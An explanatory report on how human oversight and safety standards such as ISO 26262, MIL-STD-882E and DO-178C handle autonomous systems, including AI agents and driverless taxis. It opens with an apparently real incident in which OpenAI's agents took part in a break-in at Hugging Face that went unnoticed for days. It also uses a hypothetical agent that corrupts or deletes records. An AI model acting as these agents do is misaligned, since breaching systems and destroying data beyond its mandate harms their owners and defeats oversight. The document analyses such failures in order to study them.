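OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the activity to 8 July. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate 11 days later, on 19 July, and it connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, so it knew of the break-in before OpenAI did. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, put the delay between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation at a week or more. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

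In 11 days, the faulty records agent would corrupt about 790,000 records. The worked example assumes an absence of 10 hours, which may be optimistic even for a company with security staff and monitoring tools.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to the agents. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. So the time in the formula has several parts:

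time until someone stops it = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide and act

Better monitoring helps people notice a failure sooner. It would have helped Knight Capital less, because people there noticed quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. Giving someone permission to stop a system before they understand the fault can save that time, though this will cause some unnecessary stops.

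### Steady growth and sudden jumps

When damage accumulates one record at a time, the expected loss grows smoothly with delay. Ten minutes costs twice as much as five.

The expected loss from a collision jumps when a person's reaction time exceeds the time left before impact, and then stays level. If an autonomous taxi will hit a cyclist in two seconds, a person who can brake within one second prevents the crash. A person who needs three seconds is too late, and a longer delay, even of three hours, would not make the crash worse.

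As the time available shrinks, the share of people who respond too late rises gradually rather than all at once, because some react faster than others. The drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to retake control. All of them would have retaken control in time if a hazard had left them 30 seconds, some if it had left 10 seconds, and none if it had left one second. Small changes in the time available matter most in that middle range.

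In office work, the harm from a failure can also jump, usually at deadlines. A wrong due date does little harm until the payment run. If a company keeps nightly backups for seven days, it can restore a clean copy of its records six days after they are corrupted, but by the eighth day the last clean copy is gone. Moving from weekly to fortnightly checks might therefore make a fault permanent, while moving from hourly to daily checks might only add a little repair work. Before reducing how often anyone checks the agent, the company should list such deadlines and schedule checks before them.

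### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX depended on pilots reacting in time. A flight-control function called MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when either of two sensors indicated that its angle to the oncoming air was too steep. As part of certification, Boeing had to rate the severity of MCAS activating when it shouldn't.

Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as a "major" failure. That rating is for failures that might reduce control of the aircraft or increase the crew's workload, and it is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It also determined how strict the system's safety requirements were. After two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's choice. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the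 rating assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem and correct it immediately. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed that assumption.

Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but only by moving the aircraft's stabiliser as MCAS would. The tests left out the sensor failure that might cause this movement, so they also left out the other warnings the crew would get at the same time.

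On three flights, a sensor gave a false high reading. Each crew had to deal with shaking controls that warned of a stall and with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as an aircraft that kept pushing its nose down. The three crews responded differently, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed:

- On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the crew eventually switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using, flew on with manual control and landed.
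- On the same aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, which they did not fully correct. All 189 people on board died.
- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, the crew also appear to have switched off the motor, but with the nose still trimmed down they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

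MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it, so they might have to counter it repeatedly. If a crew had a 95% chance of countering each activation, it would have only a 36% chance of countering 20 in a row. Switching off the motor would end the sequence, but the crew had to work that out while dealing with several other warnings.

Boeing rated the fault by what happens when the pilots succeed. If 99 crews in 100 had succeeded and the hundredth had crashed with 170 people aboard, the expected toll would still have been 1.7 deaths per fault. An honest assessment would have first stated the harm without the pilots' help, then given evidence for how often that help would come in time. The NTSB (2019) recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses, then build those methods into its certification rules.

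Anyone who assesses an AI agent can take the same shortcut. A company could rate a mass deletion as minor because an administrator would restore the backup, without checking whether the administrator would notice the deletion or whether the agent could delete the backup too.

### When intervention makes things worse

People cause accidents as well as prevent them, as the failed repair at Knight shows, and this is a fair criticism of human oversight. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and the aviation industry, which found that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents and particularly noted wrong responses after a malfunction.

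Accident statistics overstate this case, because they record the interventions that failed and mostly leave out the malfunctions that crews handled. If the second Lion Air crew had also landed safely, few people would have heard of the first crew's success. To know whether people help on balance, one has to count both the harm they prevent and the harm they add:

net benefit of a person = loss prevented when the system is wrong − loss caused when the person is wrong

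Suppose the agent makes a million changes, of which 100 are harmful and cost £500 each. A clerk who stops 80% of these saves £40,000. If the clerk also wrongly alters one good change in every 1,000, at £20 each, that adds £20,000 of damage, so the clerk saves £20,000 overall.

If the developer improves the agent until only 10 changes in a million are harmful, the clerk prevents £4,000 of damage but still causes £20,000. Removing the clerk would then make the records safer, even though the clerk is as careful as before.

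The clerk is worth keeping again if the improved agent still has the rare table-wiping fault described earlier. That fault adds an expected loss of £50,000 per million changes, and a clerk who stops 80% of the wipes prevents another £40,000 of loss. However, the company could get nearly all of that benefit, and avoid most of the wrong corrections, by having the clerk approve only the deletion of whole tables.

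The risk of intervening also depends on what the person has to do. Stopping an agent that edits records is usually safe, and disconnecting Knight's router would have ended the losses. Repairing a live system under pressure is much riskier. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of disconnecting, so its crew has to respond correctly as well as quickly.

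Removing people is therefore most likely to lower risk when the system rarely fails, a person would react too late, and a mistaken intervention could do serious harm. One example is a driverless taxi steering in the last second before a collision, when a passenger who grabbed the wheel could easily make things worse. Risk is most likely to rise when damage builds up or spreads over minutes or days, when a simple stop would end it, or when one rare action could permanently destroy something. Much of the records agent's work falls into this second group, as does a fault that strands a whole fleet of taxis, even if no individual taxi would be safer with a driver.

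## How standards raise the requirement when people can no longer intervene

Most safety standards use a grade to account for the loss of human intervention. An engineer rates how bad the harm from a failure could be and how likely someone is to prevent it, then looks up the grade in a table. The grade determines how much analysis, testing and review the developer has to do, and it usually goes up when nobody can step in. Standards for cars, military systems and aircraft all use such grades, but they account for human intervention in different ways.

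### Cars

ISO 26262 is the international standard for failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Its drafters adapted it from IEC 61508, the source of the SIL bands. For each hazard, an engineer chooses a class on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E4 covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time.
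- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Together these give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

For classes of 1 and above, the standard's lookup table gives the same answer as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means quality management. For the worst severity and the highest exposure, the grade therefore depends only on controllability:

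| Controllability | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2, normally controllable | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

An annex to ISO 26262 attaches rough figures to these classes. In C1, at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm; in C2, at least 90%; and in C3, fewer than 90%. A driver who fails 1 time in 10, like the plant operator in layer of protection analysis, just meets the C2 threshold.

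The grade then determines the hardware failure target and the recommended software tests. ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 10 million hours of operation for ASIL B and C, and less than one per 100 million hours for ASIL D. For software at ASIL B, it highly recommends tests that follow every branch in the code. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

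*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, applied this method to a system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. The team considered 48 driving situations, such as high speed on a divided highway with no pedestrians, and gave each hazard the worst grade it received in any of them. They also divided Level 2 cars, in which the driver is supposed to watch the road, into those designed to make sure the driver does so and those that let the driver's attention lapse.

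| Hazard | Level 1, or Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, or Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| Lane centring stops unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if someone can take over) |
| Lane centring interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |

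Four of the five hazards rise by two grades when the driver stops paying attention. The fifth, too much steering, is graded D in both cases, presumably because a car that swerves at speed can leave its lane before even an attentive driver can correct it.

The study graded what drivers are likely to do, whereas the ISO/SAE levels describe the role designers gave them. Telling drivers in the owner's manual to watch the road did not lower the grade. Becker and colleagues cited reports of drivers misusing Level 2 cars and research on how long inattentive drivers take to respond. In one study, these drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a lane-departure warning, but in others their attention took around 10 seconds to return to the road.

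The D grades for Levels 4 and 5 depend on an assumed controllability rating of C3. The team made this assumption because they found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability in automated vehicles. Some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, and no rule required a second system that could compensate for a failure in the first.

Some engineers think this assumption is too strict. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, point out that it raises the grade even for parts that contribute nothing to automation. A wiper motor, for example, fails in the same ways whether or not the car drives itself, but its maker may face stricter requirements if the car is driverless, which adds cost and makes the part harder to reuse. Because an analyst must either accept the worst case or depart from the standard, Shah and Ibarra argue for a new definition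 of controllability that covers vehicles with no one to intervene.

The same wiper motor failure may be more dangerous in a driverless taxi than in a car with a driver. A driver who loses the wipers in heavy rain slows down and pulls over. If the taxi can reliably do the same, it seems fair to count that response when setting the safety requirement. However, the response must not depend on whatever failed, just as an alarm and an automatic valve shouldn't share a sensor. Shah and Ibarra acknowledge that a new definition could accidentally introduce new risks. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) also concludes that automation undermines human control as a main way of reducing hazards, and that engineers need to rethink controllability.

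### Military systems

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, assesses most hazards by combining severity with probability. It calls determining the probability of software failure "difficult at best", so for software it replaces probability with the software's degree of control.

Severity has four categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. The financial thresholds are $1 million for a critical accident and $100,000 for a marginal one, and smaller losses fall in the negligible category. Knight Capital's $460 million loss would count as catastrophic, although nobody was hurt.

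The table below lists the five software control categories and gives the software criticality index for each combination of control category and hazard severity. An index of 1 carries the strictest requirements.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts, with no planned way to detect trouble and intervene before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
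| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who does not need to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
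| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over anything that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigour, meaning how deeply the developer must analyse and test the software:

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing |
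| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing |
| 4 | None | Safety testing |
| 5 | None | None |

The matrix gives autonomous and semi-autonomous software different indexes only when the worst outcome is critical. If someone could die, both get an index of 1. A driverless taxi graded this way would get a 1 whether or not a safety mechanism could stop it in time. The index would fall to 2 only if a person or another system had to complete each command and independent backups covered each hazard.

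This is sensible because, where lives are at stake, the developer must do the fullest analysis before anyone relies on the safety mechanism. But it also means that removing the mechanism requires no additional analysis. The standard states that this matrix does not measure risk, so another part of the safety assessment must reflect the effect of removing the mechanism.

The index also does not guarantee that anyone does the work. If a programme skips the tasks for index 1, its manager must either pay for them or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk. In the presentation *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, Whitford (2015), a practitioner, complained that programmes often stop their analysis once they have assigned an index. They then label some requirements as safety requirements and test those, which at best provides the evidence expected at index 3.

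DeLuca and Vega (2024) of the Department of Defense reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in *MIL-STD-882E* and was considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian standard. Grades from different fields are hard to compare. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the risk levels in the two standards do not align directly, so an ASIL D component under ISO 26262 does not automatically meet *MIL-STD-882E*'s requirements for index 1.

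### Aircraft

Aviation has no separate rating for controllability. Engineers rate how a failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board, and they may take the crew's expected response into account. The rating then sets how rarely the failure may occur and how rigorously the developer must build the software behind it. These are the usual values for large passenger aircraft, along with the number of objectives in DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software:

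| Worst effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major: significantly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

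A failure's severity rating already takes the crew's help into account, so removing the crew can raise the rating. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as major on the assumption that the pilots would help. Without that help, the rating would have been catastrophic, and the acceptable rate of unintended activation 10,000 times lower. A catastrophic rating also rules out designs in which a single failure can cause the accident, but one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

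These classes say little about software that learns from data, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules for it. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, sorts AI into four levels by the part that people play:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** it assists a person who decides.
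- **Level 2:** it decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI. An AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If nobody does, and a safety-related activity depends on that output, the tool must be formally qualified.

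The rules for unattended systems are the least advanced. EASA's first proposed regulations, from November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation, was still to come. Level 3 appears only in a draft guidance paper from June 2026, which covers operations where the person may be remote or absent. EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

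### The top of the scale

Grades stop rising once a hazard reaches the highest one. In the lane-centring study, a Level 2 car with a distracted driver gets the same grades as a Level 5 car with no driver. Controllability ratings also have a maximum, C3. A hazard is rated C3 if 11% of drivers would fail to avoid a crash, and it is still rated C3 when there is no driver, even though the chance that nobody prevents the crash is about nine times higher.

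ISO 26262 grades a hazard by its effects in situations that one car encounters, so a developer who follows it could give the same grade to a fault that affects one taxi and a fault that affects a thousand taxis on the same morning.

One defence of capping the scale at ASIL D is that the grade is already demanding and sets only a minimum. Developers can reduce the risk further in ways the grade doesn't record, such as making the car drive more slowly so that injuries are less severe, or adding a second, independent braking system so that they are less likely. But a company can present ASIL D as proof that it has fully replaced the driver, even though the grade would be the same for a car whose driver was looking at a phone.

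### Harm with nothing broken

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but a learned system can do harm even when every part works as designed. Suppose a driverless taxi meets a cyclist carrying a large mirror, and its software classifies the reflection as open road. The system makes this error because it has learned too little about cyclists with mirrors, even though the camera and computer work and the code has no mistakes.

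ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality", which includes harm from misuse that the developer could have foreseen. Engineers applying the standard look for conditions that expose a system's limits, such as low sun shining into a camera, and sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known.

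Engineers can reduce known hazards by improving the design or by keeping the car away from the conditions that cause them. Unknown hazards are harder to reduce because engineers must first find them through simulation and driving on real roads. Under ISO 21448, the developer sets a criterion for acceptable risk and gathers evidence that the system meets it, instead of assigning these hazards an ASIL.

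Here, removing the driver increases the number of hazardous situations instead of raising a grade. When low sun blinds the camera, an attentive driver takes over and little happens, but in a driverless taxi the same glare could cause a crash. The developer therefore has to search for many situations that would barely have mattered with a driver present.

The same problem affects the work that a grade requires. Index 1 in *MIL-STD-882E* adds an analysis of the code, which suits conventional software because the code determines what it does. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, so reading the code that runs it reveals little about whether it recognises cyclists. EASA similarly says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. In its proposed framework, EASA therefore asks for evidence about how developers selected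 and labelled data and whether the data are representative.

The older grades are still useful for learned systems. A driverless taxi's computer, brakes and power supply can all break, and it matters more that they work when there is no driver. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover different causes of crashes, so the taxi's developer needs both.

### What extra work does not prove

A stricter grade is supposed to make dangerous failures rarer, but for software nobody knows by how much. In aviation, the acceptable failure rate falls by a factor of 100 between the hazardous and catastrophic classes, but DO-178C adds only two objectives, from 69 to 71, and requires more of the checking to be independent. It would be hard to argue that these changes make the software fail 100 times less often. Under DO-178C, engineers may not treat a software level as a failure rate.

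This matters when a company uses a grade to replace a person whose failure rate it has measured. Suppose a clerk misses 1 in 10 of an agent's harmful changes. The company could remove the clerk and carry out the tasks for index 1 instead of index 2. It would then have a thorough record of analysis, but no evidence that the agent's harmful changes had become ten times rarer.

Supporters of graded rigour have a good practical case. Aviation's target failure rates are far too low to measure by testing before a system goes into use, so a standard has to demand something developers can do. Careful reviews and tests do find faults, and it makes sense to put more effort into them where the consequences of failure are worse. Airliners have an excellent safety record under this approach. Even the MCAS software followed its requirements, and the fault was in the requirements themselves.

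That record is less reassuring for unattended AI because it comes mostly from software that does not learn, in aircraft with two trained pilots. Graded work is a good reason to expect fewer faults, but a developer who needs a failure rate has to get it from another source.

### Standards for software agents

Software agents have no established equivalent of the ASIL. In a July report from an international meeting that Singapore organised, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote that governance mechanisms for agents "are only just beginning to emerge". Their ten principles for managing the risks include giving an agent as few permissions as possible, making it interruptible and keeping people able to oversee it. Some of the practices behind these principles are much more mature than others, and those for systems of several agents are still being researched.

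In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organisations consider an agent's autonomy, its access to other systems and whether its actions are reversible. These are the right factors for setting a grade, but the framework leaves organisations to decide what each combination requires.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work concentrated on security, how agents prove their identity, and how they work with other software. That work could help a company establish which agent deleted a database table and whether it had permission, but it does not tie the amount of testing required to how closely people supervise the agent.

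ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published broader AI standards. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) includes a scale of automation that runs up to full autonomy, but it is a vocabulary standard and sets no requirements for each level. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how organisations manage AI systems in general.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules depend mostly on what a system is for. Oversight measures must match the system's autonomy, but the Act has no table showing what work each level of autonomy requires.

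*MIL-STD-882E* was written for military systems, but it gives an idea of what such a table would do. In the earlier example, a fault in the records agent corrupted 30,000 records overnight and cost £1.5 million to repair, or roughly $2 million, which the standard classes as a critical loss. If a clerk has to complete each change and independent backups cover each hazard, the index is 3. If the agent acts by itself but an independent check has time to stop it, the index is 2. If the agent acts by itself and no independent check has time to stop it, the index is 1.

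To avoid Boeing's mistake with MCAS, the company would have to rate severity as if nobody stepped in. If it assumed that a clerk would halt the agent after 10 minutes, it would estimate the loss at only £25,000. The standard would class that loss as negligible, and the index would be 4 even for an agent with full control.

The company would also have to grade each kind of action separately, because one grade for the whole agent would be too strict for correcting addresses or too lax for deleting tables.

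## How safe is safe enough

A grade such as ASIL D determines how much work a developer does but sets no limit on how many people the finished taxi may injure. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from an American research institute, predicted that some people would see anything short of eliminating all risk as a compromise. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, calls zero collisions unrealistic. If some harm is tolerable, a regulator needs a way to set the limit, usually a fixed failure rate, a comparison with human performance, or a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

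### Three kinds of target

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis that each cover 50,000 miles a year, or 50 million miles in all.

Under a fixed rate, the regulator sets the limit in advance, as aviation regulators do when they allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A limit of one death per 500 million miles would allow this fleet one death every 10 years on average. The developer knows the limit before starting work, but someone has to justify it. Compliance is also hard to check, because the fleet would have to drive for about 30 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit.

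A comparative target allows no more harm than people would cause in the same job. For cars, engineers call this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so average American drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths a year over the taxi fleet's mileage. If people driving on the same streets cause deaths at half the national rate, the target allows the taxis only about one death every three years.

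The third kind of target, common in British safety law, is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose an extra sensor costs £2,000 per taxi, or £2 million for the fleet, and would prevent one death, which the regulator values at £2 million. The company would have to fit it. If the sensor cost £100,000 per taxi, the company probably wouldn't have to, but it would need to reconsider when the price fell. Under ALARP alone, a dangerous taxi could pass if every remedy were too expensive, so regulators usually combine it with a maximum tolerable risk.

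The prevailing test in the US and the EU is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Koopman and Widen consider it similar in practice to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), because regulators applying either test tend to focus less on the overall rate of harm than on whether the company should have reduced a particular danger further.

### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules approved in June 2026 require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but set no fixed performance figures (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules have two versions. One is a technical regulation that countries such as the US, China and Canada can choose to write into their own law. The other, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A treaty notice from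 the United Nations (2026) gives those countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will take effect at about the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The draft principles of June 2026 set the minimum at the same level of safety as a careful and competent driver.

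Matching a careful driver is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such people drive a tenth of all miles and crash six times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 times that of careful drivers, so a taxi that matched a careful driver would crash a third less often than the average. The car industry has sometimes aimed lower. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a paper by 11 companies, set the goal of a positive risk balance, meaning less overall risk than average human driving.

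Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* argues that the criterion is too weak because human driving caused more than 40,000 deaths in 2023. It proposes a tenfold improvement overall and performance no worse than human driving in any single operational design domain. The death toll is poor evidence against the criterion, since it includes deaths caused by drunk and distracted drivers, whom the criterion excludes. But most crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from careless ones, so regulators have no ready figure for how often careful drivers crash.

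The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, crash rates vary by road type, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle has been authorised.

### A model driver or a list of behaviours

Without a number, a manufacturer has to decide what "competent and careful" means for its own vehicle. UNECE, the UN body that wrote the new rules, explains them in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), where ADS stands for automated driving system. In May 2026 the UK proposed an amendment to this document that would require manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They could use either a reference driver or a set of behaviours. UNECE's later revision of the text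 adds that neither approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may combine them.

The death rate for human drivers, and so the benchmark for a driverless taxi, varies by country. Koopman and Widen put the UK rate at one death per 192 million miles, so a driverless taxi that only matched American drivers would kill about 2.6 times as many people per mile as British drivers do.

A reference driver is a model of a person, for example one who starts braking a second after a hazard appears. Engineers simulate a dangerous situation and compare the taxi's response with the model's. The result is a clear pass or fail, but it depends on when the simulation starts. In the essay *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects that Waymo's version covers only what happens once a conflict is directly observable, and so gives no credit for slowing down beforehand.

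Slowing down early can matter as much as reacting quickly. If a cyclist swerves in front of a vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour on a dry road, a reference driver who takes one second to react stops in about 26 metres, and an autonomous taxi that takes 0.2 seconds stops in about 16. A careful driver who saw the cyclist wobbling and had already slowed to 20 miles an hour stops in about 15 metres, even with a one-second reaction time. A taxi that kept to 30 would therefore stop in a much shorter distance than the reference driver, but a slightly longer one than the careful driver.

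The behaviour-based approach can cover that kind of anticipation. The UK's draft calls for controlling the vehicle well, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting safely with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which would define a competent and careful driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

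The UK government reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful driver, a fleet of such vehicles will be as safe as careful drivers. Inferring safety from behaviour is less reliable for software than for people. A person who handles an hour of varied traffic well probably understands roads in general, but software might drive impeccably for a month and then stop in the middle of a junction because a power cut has turned off the traffic lights. A behaviour test therefore needs to check for failures that no examiner would think to look for in a person.

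### The argument from less harm

Many people in the industry hold that if the machine causes less harm than people do, regulators should allow it. For driverless taxis, the argument has four premises:

1. The taxis cause less harm per mile than the people who would otherwise drive.
2. They mostly replace human driving instead of adding to traffic, so total harm falls.
3. Regulators can know this when they make the decision.
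4. A fall in total harm is enough to justify permission, whoever suffers the remaining harm and however it happens.

Bhargava and Berkey argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) that, under certain conditions, driving yourself would become as wrong as driving drunk, and a ban on new conventional cars would be justified for much the same reasons as compulsory vaccination. The German ethics commission's rule is much weaker. It makes a reduction in harm necessary for a licence, whereas the industry's argument treats it as sufficient.

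Total harm may not fall even if autonomous taxis are safer per mile, because cheap taxis may attract people who would have taken a train or stayed at home. If the taxis cause 20% less harm per mile but people travel 30% more miles by car, total harm rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). This is a reason to count total harm, but not necessarily a reason to refuse permission, because the extra trips also have value to the people who make them.

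### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, accepts that automated vehicles should be no worse than human drivers on average. He argues that this is only one of several conditions they should meet.

One of his concerns is that an average can conceal who gets hurt. If people riding in driverless cars never died but pedestrian deaths tripled, about 22,600 pedestrians would die each year in the US instead of about 7,500, yet total road deaths would still fall from around 40,000. Passengers would be safer, while pedestrians, who may never have used a driverless car, would face more danger. The safety charity RoSPA similarly warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons can mask important differences. The UK draft addresses this concern by saying that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate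 increase in risk to any group of road users".

A requirement that driverless taxis leave no group of road users worse off is hard to apply, because comparing many groups makes false alarms likely. Suppose a regulator compares 20 groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each. Even if the taxis are as safe as human drivers for every group, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off. The regulator would need to require a larger difference before counting a group as worse off, or compare fewer groups, chosen in advance.

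Automation also causes kinds of harm that are rare with human drivers. A driverless taxi that stops in its lane may block a fire engine, and crash statistics won't include the harm caused by the delay. A taxi that brakes for no visible reason may cause the car behind to hit it. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that has twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers, but whose operator blames the driver behind for every one. They argue that a company should have to beat the human baseline both for crashes that are its fault and for crashes overall.

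Better equipment can hide such problems. In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, driverless cars have 10% fewer fatal crashes than ordinary cars, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. The software drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. A fair comparison would put the human driver in an equally modern car.

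Negligence is a separate issue. If a self-driving taxi runs a red light and kills someone, the company cannot excuse it by pointing to the lives its fleet has saved. Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A defender of the taxis could reply that courts can punish the company for that crash without taking the whole fleet off the road, just as they punish a drunk driver without banning driving. But the analogy is imperfect, because all the taxis use the same software. If a flaw in it makes one taxi run a red light, others may do the same, and the equivalent of taking away the drunk driver's licence would be to stop the whole fleet.

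Koopman combines several of these concerns in a thought experiment. All cars in the US become autonomous and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Most people would find this outcome unacceptable, though the example is deliberately extreme and doesn't show how much weight fairness should get in ordinary cases. A regulator applying ALARP would also insist on the obvious remedy of making the cars stop at red lights near schools, however far total deaths had fallen.

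The comparison is also most uncertain when regulators need it most. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a poorly chosen baseline could hide a real difference between driverless taxis and human drivers. They expect predictions about deaths to remain unproven until vehicles have driven hundreds of millions of miles. Injuries are common enough to measure sooner, but a good injury record does not rule out a rare fatal fault. Each software update also partly changes the system being measured.

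Koopman proposes minimum conditions and requires a vehicle to meet all of them. They include a positive risk balance, competent defensive driving, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, obedience to road rules and conformity with safety standards. Requiring all of them protects people whose higher risk would not show up in an average, but it also means that a vehicle could save many lives and still fail.

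### What delay costs

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to more road deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this case in 2017 in *The Enemy of Good*, which estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect vehicles. According to Koopman and Widen, the report popularised the view that regulators should allow the vehicles once they are 10% safer than humans.

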